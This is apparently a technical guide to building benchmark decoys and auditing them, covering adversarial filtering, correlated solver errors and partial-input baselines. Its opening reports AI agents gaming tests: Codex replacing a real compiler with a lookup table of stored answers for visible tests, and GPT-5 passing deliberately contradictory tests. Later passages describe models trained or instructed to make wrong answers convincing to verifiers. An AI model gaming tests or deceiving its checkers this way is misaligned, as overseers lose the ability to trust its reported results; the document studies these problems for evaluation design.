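*SpecBench* treats any positive gap as reward hacking, but two of its examples have quite different causes. In one run, Codex was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It instead produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of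 the hidden ones, but the search method kept the table because its visible score was higher.

The database program with the 65-point gap contained no such trick. The agent had written a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information about a joined table. According to the paper, this wasn't deliberate, and its review of the generated programs found that deliberate exploits were rare.

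Other results in the paper also suggest that unfinished work is the more common cause. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if combining features is difficult. Adding combined tests to the visible suite cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once it had tests to guide it. But the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others.

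The decoy label depends only on the program's behaviour, not on why the program is wrong. However, a claim about the agent requires looking at the code or the record of the run.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the visible tests to contradict the specification, for example by altering an expected answer from 2 to 3, and tells the agent to follow the specification. A program that follows the specification must then fail, so a passing score is itself evidence of a shortcut. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer had changed, but only 2.9% of the equivalent tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are self-contained programming problems. The ImpossibleBench tasks contain no decoys in the sense used for the garage and the hotels, because no genuine solution gets the same visible score.

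The altered tests need checking too. Zhong and colleagues ran theirs on the original correct patch and on an empty patch, and removed any test that either patch passed, which eliminated 8.8% of the SWE-bench alterations that changed a single answer. If those had stayed in, an honest solution could have counted as cheating.

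## Selecting decoys that fool a reference solver

A hidden test can prove that a program is wrong, but not that it would fool anyone. The garage program with `hours <= 4`, for example, is easy to spot. To find more convincing decoys, a builder can show each confirmed decoy to a reference solver, a model that tries to reject it, and keep the ones the solver accepts. Researchers call this adversarial filtering. It makes benchmarks harder, but it also makes their scores difficult to interpret.

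### The loop

1. Propose a batch of candidates, such as altered versions of the garage program.
2. Discard any that miss the visible signal. For the garage, these are the programs that fail a visible test.
3. Confirm that each remaining candidate is wrong, using hidden tests or a person. The reference solver must play no part in this step, because the builder is looking for its mistakes.
4. Show the solver each decoy and ask whether it is correct. Mix in genuine solutions, since a solver that accepts everything would let every decoy through.
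5. Keep the decoys that the solver accepts.
6. Repeat with new candidates and a fresh solver, or with the same solver after training it on the decoys kept so far.

One run per decoy in step 4 isn't enough. Suppose a solver wrongly accepts any decoy 20% of the time at random. It accepts about 200 of 1,000 decoys, but if the builder runs it again on those 200, it rejects about 160 of them, because they were no harder than the rest. If the builder keeps only decoys that the solver accepts in all four of four runs, only one or two in 1,000 pass by chance. A further run, not used for selection, gives a fair estimate of how often the kept decoys fool this solver.

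The builder should choose the stopping rule in advance. A sensible rule is to stop when there are enough decoys, the budget runs out, or a fresh solver's rejection rate on the kept decoys has not fallen for two rounds.

The log should include every candidate, with the step that removed it, the evidence that it is wrong, the solver's exact version and prompt, and the solver's answer in each run. Without the discarded decoys, nobody can work out how hard the set was before selection.

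### Filtering a fixed pool

*SWAG* (Zellers et al., 2018) used an early version of the loop to build 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. In one, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and in the correct ending she sets her fingers on the keys. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and the filter reduced these to nine. In each round, the filter trained a classifier on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other 20%, it replaced up to two easily rejected endings per question with others that the classifier rated more likely to be real.

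The classifier combined four simple models that used only stylistic features. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People then checked the remaining endings. They could answer 88% of the finished questions, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

Soon afterwards, a new language model called BERT scored over 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that BERT scored 74.8% even when it saw only the endings, without the scene they were supposed to complete. With the words in each ending scrambled as well, it still scored 60.4%, where guessing would give 25%. A filter removes only the cues that its reference solver can use, and the four simple models couldn't detect the generated endings' recognisable style.

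The same researchers then reran the filter with BERT as the reference solver. BERT's accuracy levelled off at about 75% on SWAG's generated endings, but fell below 30% on endings from GPT, a better language model. If a solver's accuracy levels off far above chance, the builder should change the generator, because the pool has too few convincing candidates for more filtering to help.

AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering, needs no pool of spare answers. It takes a finished dataset and deletes the easy questions. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed it in detail. A language model first converts every question into a list of numbers, once only. AFLite then trains many quick classifiers on random parts of the data and tests each on the rest. A question's predictability score is

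correct predictions / all predictions made when the question was in the test part

If 34 of 40 classifiers get a question right, its score is 0.85. Each round deletes up to k of the highest-scoring questions, if they reach a threshold. The process stops when fewer than k questions reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AFLite kept 182,000 of 550,000 training examples, and model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. On a decoy benchmark, AFLite would delete the whole item, including its genuine solution, so a builder with spare decoys should replace the easy ones instead.

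### People writing against a model

Unlike a filter, which selects from existing candidates, a person can invent a new way to fool the solver. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave paid workers a passage and a label, such as "definitely incorrect", and asked them to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misjudge. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times, or ten in later rounds. Two other people checked each statement that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements.

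After the first round, Nie and colleagues replaced BERT with a stronger model, RoBERTa, and trained it partly on the statements they had collected. The average number of attempts rose from 3.4 to 6.4. They also reserved some workers for the test set, so that no model could learn those workers' habits from the training data.

This work is expensive. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, spent about $50,000 and seven months collecting some 150,000 questions. Their study is useful for judging the method because they randomly assigned workers to fool BERT, fool another model, ELECTRA, or write questions with no model to fool.

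### Models writing against a checker

A model can also learn to write the decoys. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposed prover-verifier games, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier of an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to school mathematics problems with known answers in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

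In each round, a small verifier first learned to predict which solutions were correct, using solutions from earlier rounds. A larger prover then trained by reinforcement learning in a randomly assigned "helpful" or "sneaky" role. In the sneaky role, any wrong solution earned more reward than any correct one, and wrong solutions earned more when the verifier rated them more likely to be correct. The sneaky prover is a decoy generator, and the known answers serve the purpose of step 3.

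Generating a wrong answer and making it convincing can be separate jobs. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one fixed model to choose the answer and another to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. A decoy builder could likewise choose the wrong answer in advance and train a model only to present it convincingly.

Without training, few attempts may produce a decoy that fools the solver. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answer to each of 198 difficult questions and instructed it to defend a wrong one to a smaller verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs. It did so in 18 runs when the instructions also mentioned that the verifier was smaller and asked for a convincing defence, but chance could explain the difference. At those rates, a builder needs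 11 to 17 attempts per decoy on average.

For programs, the checker can be a test suite. *Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, a system in which one agent writes tests and another writes mutants that change a single line. Neither agent is trained during the loop. The testing agent sees each surviving mutant and writes a test to kill it. The mutant agent then aims at lines where mutants survived and at lines that no test runs. Over nine turns, the share of real bugs that the tests detected rose from 35.3% to 67.6%.

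AdverTest gives the testing agent the last turn because its purpose is to produce good tests. A decoy builder should give the mutant agent the last turn and keep the mutants that survive the tests, after confirming that they are wrong. AdverTest checks only that mutants compile. Of those that compiled, 36.2% survived, and Chang and colleagues report that 3.45% were equivalent to the original. If the 3.45% is a share of all compiled mutants, nearly a tenth of the survivors behave correctly, since every equivalent mutant survives.

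Builders of recent agent benchmarks, such as Deng and colleagues and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, more often filter whole tasks by whether models can do them. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes a related process for building a benchmark of verifiers from the responses of 53 language models. People labelled the responses that had received inconsistent automatic judgements, and most were wrong. Looking for such disagreement is an easy way to find decoys that fool one judge but not all.

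### How selection changes the scores

Suppose solvers A and B each reject 80% of 1,000 decoys, and the builder keeps only the 200 that A accepts. A scores 0% on those 200 because it accepted all of them. If B's errors are independent of A's, B still rejects about 160 of them and scores about 80%, so the benchmark shows a gap of about 80 points between two equally good solvers.

Real solvers tend to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose A and B both accept 120 of the 1,000 decoys, and each accepts another 80 that the other rejects. Both still reject 80% overall, but B now rejects only 80 of the 200 decoys kept for fooling A, or 40%. In general, if A and B each reject a share r of all decoys and their errors have correlation ρ (0.5 in this example), B rejects a share r(1 − ρ) of the decoys that A accepts.

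A third solver, C, rejects only 70% of the decoys, but its errors are independent of A's.

| Solver | All 1,000 decoys | The 200 that A accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B, errors correlated with A's | 80% | 40% |
| C, errors independent of A's | 70% | 70% |

C ranks first although it is the worst of the three. A developer can therefore climb the leaderboard with a model that makes different mistakes from the reference solver's, even if it makes just as many. Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn of this incentive in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*

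Data from Kaushik and colleagues suggest how strongly two models' errors can be correlated. RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 28.6% of a random sample of questions written to fool BERT, but to only 7.3% of the questions that had actually fooled it. If the two models' errors were independent, these figures would be about the same. The drop implies a correlation of roughly 0.7, though the study defined a wrong answer slightly differently when selecting questions than when scoring answers.

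Newer models also share errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a finding that nine frontier judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. The standard formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), then gives an average correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, a judge that normally rejects 80% of decoys would reject about 45% of those chosen to fool one of the other judges.

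### Hard for one solver or hard in general?

Correlated errors help explain why critics and defenders of adversarial filtering both have good evidence. Defenders can cite HellaSwag, where the filtered questions were hard for every model, but BERT, the strongest model, still came first even though it was the reference solver. BERT scored 47.3%, GPT scored 41.7%, and an older model that had reached 59% on SWAG scored 33.3%. People scored 95.6%.

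Kirchner and colleagues trained their sneaky prover only against small verifiers, but people working under a time limit became worse at judging its solutions over the rounds of training. So the prover learned more than a trick that worked on one model.

The critics' best evidence comes from *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which ran AFLite on four language datasets with each of 18 models as the reference solver. Stronger reference solvers generally produced sets that were harder for every model, as the defenders would expect. But when the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being ranked, that model nearly always fell in the rankings, usually by several places, and never rose.

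The rest of the ranking was unstable too. On MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score 33%. With 18 models that close together, a few lucky answers can change their order, so some of the instability is probably noise rather than bias. On two multiple-choice datasets where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

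The first two test sets in Adversarial NLI each penalise the model that workers were trying to fool, so neither gives a fair comparison of BERT and RoBERTa. On the first round's test set, written to fool BERT, RoBERTa scored 68.7% and BERT 44.2% after both had trained on that round's data. On the second round's test set, written to fool RoBERTa, the same RoBERTa and BERT models scored 19.3% and 32.6%.

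Training experiments give mixed support to the idea that filtering removes shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the filtered third of SNLI and evaluated it on HANS, which tests whether models rely on three misleading sentence patterns. This model beat one trained on the full dataset by 5.7, 18.1 and 16.8 points on the three patterns. Kaushik and colleagues found that models trained on adversarially written questions usually did worse on a varied set of other datasets than models trained on ordinary questions. These experiments measure what models learn from such data, so they are only indirect evidence about its value as a test.

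A selected set can give a decoy builder a good source of difficult cases, but its scores don't measure how often a solver would fall for decoys in general. Bowman and Dahl add that the set can lose coverage. If the reference solver catches every off-by-one error, the finished benchmark contains none, so its results won't show whether a new model misses them.

### Mistakes collect in the kept set

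A reference solver also accepts candidates that are correct. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 "decoys" confirmed in step 3 are actually right answers. A solver that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones keeps 18 of those 20, along with 98 of the 980 real decoys. Mislabelled items rise from 2% of the set to 16%. If a stronger solver rejects 99% of wrong answers and still accepts 90% of right ones, it keeps only about ten real decoys, and the same 18 mislabelled items make up almost two-thirds of the set.

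Adversarial NLI fits this pattern. Where the model disagreed with the writer, other people agreed with the writer's label 62% of the time in the first round and 49% in the second, which used a stronger model. In HellaSwag, people at first answered only 60% of the filtered video questions correctly, because many of the "wrong" endings were plausible. Replacing the endings that people found realistic, over several rounds, raised this to 94%.

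Phang and colleagues found that stronger reference solvers selected questions on which the original annotators had agreed less. They couldn't tell whether those questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In an apparently conflicting result, AFLite removed most of the points that Le Bras and colleagues had deliberately mislabelled in a test with artificial data. However, they had mislabelled only points to which they had also added an artificial cue. The cue probably made the wrong labels easy to predict, and ordinary labelling mistakes have no such cue.

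Automating the confirmation step could make this problem worse. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to check solutions to other agents' tasks. In all 36 configurations tested, these programs were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. If a builder used such a program in step 3, the program would label some correct answers as wrong, and a good reference solver would then keep them as decoys because they are correct.

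Some of the other items are real decoys that fool the solver for a superficial reason. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a single symbol, or a generic phrase like those that open worked solutions, often got a wrong answer accepted. Such tricks raised the average rate of false acceptance to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B but only 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A generator that trains against a weak checker may learn these tricks instead of writing subtler faults. The review also cites a model that was trained against an automatic judge of reasoning steps and lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its responses. A builder can run the same check by rewording each kept decoy without changing the fault. If the solver rejects the reworded decoy, the original wording had fooled it.

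### Safeguards

The builder can test decoys on models from different developers and keep those that fool at least two. Several copies of one model don't provide the same variety. In its later rounds, Adversarial NLI switched at random between versions of RoBERTa trained from different starting points, and RoBERTa still scored far below chance on the resulting test sets. Phang and colleagues suggest that a varied group of models may reduce the unfairness to any one of them but won't solve low annotator agreement.

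A model family held out of selection gives a better estimate of how hard the decoys are for other models. If the reference solvers reject 5% of the kept decoys and the held-out family rejects 75%, most of those decoys exploit quirks of the reference solvers. The held-out family's rejection rate can still be too low, because families share errors.

People should check every kept decoy, or a large random sample if there are too many. They should see the decoys mixed with genuine solutions and decoys the solver rejected, without knowing which are which. Tracing a program's failing test to a sentence in the task takes longer than reading a multiple-choice ending, but it leaves less room for opinion.

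An unfiltered comparison set takes almost no extra work, since the builder already has the candidates. Before running the solver, the builder sets aside a random 200 of the confirmed decoys. Solver B from the earlier example would score about 80% on these, give or take 5 or 6 points, and 40% on the selected ones. Publishing both figures lets readers see how much of the difficulty comes from selection. The comparison set also keeps the kinds of mistake that the reference solver always catches.

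The builder shouldn't rank any model used in selection against models that weren't, and should be similarly cautious with later versions of the same model. Bowman and Dahl suggest a fairer adversarial comparison that measures how hard it is to collect valid examples that fool each system. A decoy builder could run the same loop separately against each model, with the same generator and budget, and report how many attempts each confirmed decoy took.

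## Testing whether decoys can be spotted without the task

A decoy that fools the reference solver may still contain a cue that identifies it as a decoy, as the wrong endings in SWAG did. A builder can check for such cues before publishing by running a partial-input baseline, which gives a model too little of each item to solve it properly. If the model still picks out the genuine solutions, it must be using something other than the discriminating evidence.

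### The procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the method in general terms. For a set of hotel pairs, each with one genuine solution and one decoy, it works like this:

1. Choose what to withhold. The builder might remove the traveller's messages and keep the two hotel pages.
2. Reduce every item in the same way, including the items the model will train on.
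3. Train and test on separate folds. The builder divides the pairs into five equal parts, or folds, trains a new model on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every fold has had its turn as the test. Each pair then has a prediction from a model that never trained on it.
4. Compare the accuracy with chance, which is 50% for pairs in random order. If the genuine hotel comes first in 60% of pairs, always picking the first hotel scores 60%, so the builder should also compare the result with the best constant guess.

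Reading through the items can't replace a test. Feng and colleagues point out that people judge examples one by one, while these cues show only across the whole set. For example, a 340-word hotel page looks normal on its own, even if nearly all the decoys have about 340 words and the genuine hotels about 300.

The models that ranked DUD-E molecules without seeing the protein were partial-input baselines too, but the best-known case comes from language data.

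### Guessing from the second sentence

SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding how a second sentence relates to a first. To build it, researchers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked them to write a sentence for each of three labels: definitely true given the caption, might be true, and definitely not true.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a classifier on only the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in the workers' sentences, without the captions. It chose the right label 67.0% of the time, while always giving the most common label would score 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same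 kind of test on ten datasets, and its model beat the most common label on six of them, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

The cues came from the workers' habits. Someone who has to write three sentences about every caption soon finds a quick way to write each one.

| Label | Quick way to write it | Resulting cues |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely true | Make a detail more general | "animal", "outdoors", "at least"; short sentences |
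| Might be true | Add a reason or a description | "because", "tall", "favorite"; long sentences |
| Definitely not true | Deny the caption or change the activity | "nobody", "no", "sleeping" |

The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their worked example described dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors", and both words became strong cues for the "definitely true" label. The same could happen if a builder puts one sample decoy in a language model's prompt.

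Even the most predictive words were fairly rare. The classifier did well by combining many weak cues, so a builder who searches for a single giveaway word may not find one.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions by whether the classifier had answered them correctly. Three models that read both sentences scored 92% to 93% on the SNLI questions the classifier got right, but only 69% to 73% on the rest.

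Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in sentences written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that language models write in similar ways. Using several models to write decoys may therefore hide these cues less than a builder would expect.

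### Four audits for agent tasks

By 2019, researchers had applied partial-input baselines to agent tasks. Feng and colleagues list examples from visual navigation and embodied question answering, where an agent explores a simulated building to find the answer. To test decoys, the builder can run four audits. In each one, the builder shows a model matched pairs in random order and asks which candidate is genuine.

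| Audit | What the model gets | What a score above chance suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates without the instructions | Both hotel pages, but no request and no message thread | The pages differ in style, or they reveal what the task is about |
| Metadata only | File names, list position, length, file size, timestamps | The builder made or stored the two groups differently |
| Code style without the specification | Counts of comments and blank lines, line lengths, naming style | The correct programs and decoys have different authors or tools |
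| Visible signal alone | Price and rating, or the visible test results | The matching failed |

The first audit can fail even if the pages are equally well written. Hotels A and B differ only in their entrances, so a model that compares them can guess that the entrance matters. It can also guess that the traveller wants a level entrance, because few people would prefer nine steps. It then picks Hotel A without having seen the message about the wheelchair.

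Metadata is the easiest to audit, since a small classifier can handle a few numbers per candidate. If the builder saved the correct garage programs in March and the decoys in April, an agent can separate them by listing the files by date. A filename like `fee_mutant_3.py` is an even clearer clue because it labels the program as a mutant.

For code style, the model should get only the counts, not the code. A strong model that reads the whole garage program may work out what it is for and notice that capping the hours is odd. The result would then reflect reasoning about the program's purpose as well as its style.

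The visible-signal audit checks the matching a second time, so if it fails, the candidates need to be matched again. A score far below chance also indicates a cue, as it does with the AUC.

A high score on the first audit doesn't show what caused it. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for questions about images, where the excess it measures combines general knowledge, patterns in the answer options and memory of the benchmark. The narrower audits can help locate the cue. If an audit using only length scores nearly as high as one using the full pages, length is probably most of the problem.

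### The Test-Set Stress-Test

The most thorough recent version of the method is the Test-Set Stress-Test, which Brown, Yang and colleagues published in November 2025 in *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”*. They applied it to benchmarks that ask questions about images or videos, withholding the visual input and keeping the text.

They train on the test set because a separate training set, even one made the same way, may lack the accidental patterns in the set that the builder will publish. They divide the test questions into five folds, fine-tune a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the text and answers of four folds, and test it on the fifth. Repeating this for each fold takes about 20 minutes in total on four data-centre GPUs.

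A second version replaces the language model with a random forest. It runs on an ordinary processor and uses features that the researchers choose, such as how often each object is the right answer in the training folds. Here are the accuracies on the four benchmarks, all without pictures:

| Benchmark | Language model, untrained | Language model, trained | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% | 75.5% |
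| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% | 43.5% |
| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% | – |
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% | – |

The gains were largest on CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, whose questions come from templates. People and language models wrote the questions in the other two benchmarks, and Brown and colleagues considered it infeasible to design random-forest features for them. On CV-Bench, features aimed at known patterns let the random forest slightly outperform the language model.

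The random forest also shows which cues matter. One VSI-Bench task asks for the length of an object's longest side in centimetres. The average size of that kind of object in the training folds accounted for 0.968 of the forest's total feature importance of 1. Dishwashers in the dataset average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size closely without the video. Other cues came from accidental patterns in the benchmark. In questions about the order in which objects appear, a clock always came fourth when the correct sequence included one.

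Brown and colleagues count any pattern that makes the picture unnecessary as a shortcut in a test of vision, wherever the pattern comes from. Knowing the size of a dishwasher can therefore be a shortcut, even if using that knowledge doesn't seem like cheating. The same standard suits decoys. If an agent can pick Hotel A by knowing that people prefer level entrances, the item doesn't test whether the agent went back through the thread.

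Besides overall accuracy, the method gives each question a bias score, s(x), the probability the model assigned to the right answer when the question was in the test fold. With hotel pairs, a score of 0.95 would mark a pair that is easy to solve without the messages, and 0.5 would be no better than chance.

Brown and colleagues used the random forest's scores to prune VSI-Bench. Their procedure, much like AFLite, repeatedly removes a small batch of high-scoring questions, retrains the forest, and rescores the rest. Rescoring matters because each removal changes the remaining set. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of deleting every "definitely not true" sentence that contains the word "no", which makes the word a cue for the other two labels.

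According to the paper's appendix, pruning removed 937 of 3,056 questions. The share removed ranged from 26% of questions about order of appearance to 37% of questions about counting. The researchers tested the smaller set, VSI-Bench-Debiased, on a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, before and after training the model on 10,000 similar questions.

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Original: with video | Original: without | Debiased: with video | Debiased: without |
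|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7% | 25.9% | 31.3% | 20.3% |
| After training | 57.1% | 44.7% | 48.7% | 32.0% |

For the trained model, the benefit of seeing the video rose from 12.4 points on the original set to 16.6 on the debiased one. For the untrained model, it hardly changed, from 10.8 to 11.0. So pruning reduced what a model could gain by learning the patterns, though the evidence comes from a single model. Some patterns may remain, since the random forest that chose the questions had scored 13 points below the language model on VSI-Bench. A later paper, *Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation*, reports that VSI-Bench scores depend strongly on things the benchmark isn't meant to measure, including the object category and the value of the right answer.

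### What an untrained model misses

A quicker audit would ask a language model to guess, without training it. That audit would have wrongly suggested that VSI-Bench was safe. Without video, the untrained Qwen model scored 25.0%, below the 34.0% from giving the most frequent answers. After training, the same model scored 56.4%.

A model that hasn't been trained on a benchmark's examples can use only its prior knowledge. That may include the height of a refrigerator, but not the fact that clocks come fourth in this benchmark. Similarly, a model shown one pair of hotel pages has no basis for preferring the shorter page, but it would have one after seeing a hundred pairs with their answers.

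Training the auditor is fair even though the agents that take the test won't see the answers, because developers often train on data made in the same way as a benchmark. For example, training LLaVA on the 10,000 similar questions raised its score by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent improvement in understanding video didn't depend on the video.

### Answer choices without the question

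Researchers have run more of these audits on multiple-choice benchmarks than on any other kind. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the choices alone.

| Benchmark | Chance | Choices only, after training |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
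| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10% | 51% |

Several of these benchmarks revise older ones. TruthfulQA v2 has only one wrong choice per question, because models could often solve the original by picking the odd one out, but the trained model still scored 83%. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag on which untrained models did less well from the choices alone, but the trained model scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU with wrong answers written by a language model. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 23% on it, so an audit using an untrained model would also have found only part of the leak there.

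Chandak and colleagues treat success from the choices alone as a shortcut, but Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, question whether it always is. They gave 12 models only the choices from three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning contained some superficial tricks, such as picking the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen, but often the model tried to reconstruct the missing question. On ARC, these reconstructions were right 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, but only 9% of the time when it answered wrongly.

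*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction in an audit of 12 benchmarks. It counts a question as having a shortcut only if models pick the right choice but guess the hidden question incorrectly. On TruthfulQA, this lowered the share of questions with a shortcut from 83% to 6%. The 6% figure is approximate because the language model that compared the guessed questions with the real ones agreed with human judges only 82% of the time.

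The distinction is reasonable for a science exam, since a student who can reconstruct the question probably knows the subject. It is less of an excuse for a decoy, because the hotel item partly tests whether the agent discovers that access matters, and a model that infers this from the two pages has skipped that part of the test. A builder should still record how the model spotted the decoy, because rewriting the pages in one style won't stop a model from guessing the objective.

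*Video-Index* (Song, Xu et al., 2026), the largest recent audit, tested 115 video benchmarks. On 78 of them, either Claude Opus 5, given only the answer options, or a rule that always chose the most common answer position scored significantly above chance. On 17, the better of the two came within five points of a reference model given the video, though on some of these the reference model was close to chance. Adding the question text brought another 13 benchmarks within that margin.

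Song and colleagues also tried methods that, like the Stress-Test, learn from the answers to other questions in the same test. Only five more benchmarks reached the five-point margin with these methods, so the large gains on CV-Bench and VSI-Bench may not be typical. However, most of the methods were simpler than fine-tuning a language model, and a benchmark can leak heavily without reaching that margin.

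Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, audited 11,990 four-option questions from the Ukrainian exam for judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight random orders, and chose correctly 38.3% of the time. It got 1,419 questions right in all eight orders, whereas guessing would produce about 0.2. Simple rules such as choosing the longest option scored 30% at most. Ovcharov concludes that the right options were recognisable because they read like real law. LEXam, whose options refer to statements in the question ("i and iii"), is a useful control because the same test found only chance performance on it.

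The choice of auditor also matters. After Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku could guess, Haiku scored 20.4% on the rest, but GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of them right without seeing the question.

### Getting the folds and the baseline right

Related items have to stay in the same fold. Suppose Hotel A is the genuine solution in five pairs. If three of them are in the training folds, the model can memorize Hotel A and choose it in the other two, even if the hotel pages contain no general cue. Splitting a pair across folds causes the opposite error. A model trained to label one garage program genuine will probably give the same label to a decoy that differs by one line, so its score can fall below chance and hide a real leak.

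This problem is common. Song and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up at least half the questions in 63 of the benchmarks they examined. Brown and colleagues don't describe keeping questions about the same room together, so part of their gain on VSI-Bench could come from overlap between questions.

A model's preference for one answer position can also look like a leak. In Ovcharov's audit, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without seeing the question, which seems to beat chance. But it answered "A" 92% of the time, and "A" was correct for 29% of the questions, so this preference alone would have given it a score of 28.7%. To correct for this in three other models, Ovcharov put the right answer in each position in turn and averaged the results. For decoys, the builder can show every pair in both orders and count the two answers as one observation. A model that always picks the first candidate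 then scores exactly 50%.

### Testing for significance

For an untrained model and unrelated pairs, an ordinary binomial test can show whether a score is better than guessing. A trained audit needs more care, because the models for different folds share most of their training data. A permutation test allows for this. The builder tosses a coin for each pair, swaps the labels "genuine" and "decoy" on heads, and reruns the whole cross-validation. After 999 such runs,

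p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real one) / 1,000

If 11 of the 999 shuffled runs do as well, p is 0.012. A single coin toss sets the labels for all pairs that share a hotel, so that no hotel is labelled genuine in one pair and a decoy in another. At 20 minutes a run, 999 runs of the language-model version would take about two weeks, so a random forest is more practical here.

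The builder should also report an interval for the score. If an untrained model picks the genuine solution in 120 of 200 pairs, the score is 60% and the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, runs from 53% to 67%. When pairs are related, a bootstrap gives a better interval. The builder repeatedly draws whole groups of related pairs at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time.

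Running many audits raises the chance of a false alarm. If the builder tests the five kinds of metadata separately and runs the other three audits, that makes eight tests. If the tests are independent and there is no leak, the probability that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test would need a p-value below 0.05 / 8, or 0.00625.

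That correction reduces false reports of a leak, but a builder usually has more to lose by missing a real one, and a stricter threshold makes leaks easier to miss. It is safer to treat any audit with p below 0.05 as a warning and repeat it on new pairs, and to keep the corrected threshold for published claims that a benchmark leaks.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose a cue lets a model pick the genuine solution 60% of the time. The builder wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If q is the accuracy that the cue allows, the number of pairs needed is about

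n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5))²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With q = 0.6, the required number of pairs is (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.1², which rounds up to 194, and detecting weaker cues takes far more pairs.

| Accuracy the cue allows | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

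With only 50 pairs, a model needs 33 right answers for a significant result, and a model using a cue that is right 60% of the time gets that many only about 24% of the time. If it gets 28 right, the interval runs from 42% to 69%, which includes both chance and a cue that identifies the genuine solution in two pairs out of three. An audit of this size therefore gives very little evidence, and the selector audit in *Ambig-DS* was about as small, with 51 tasks.

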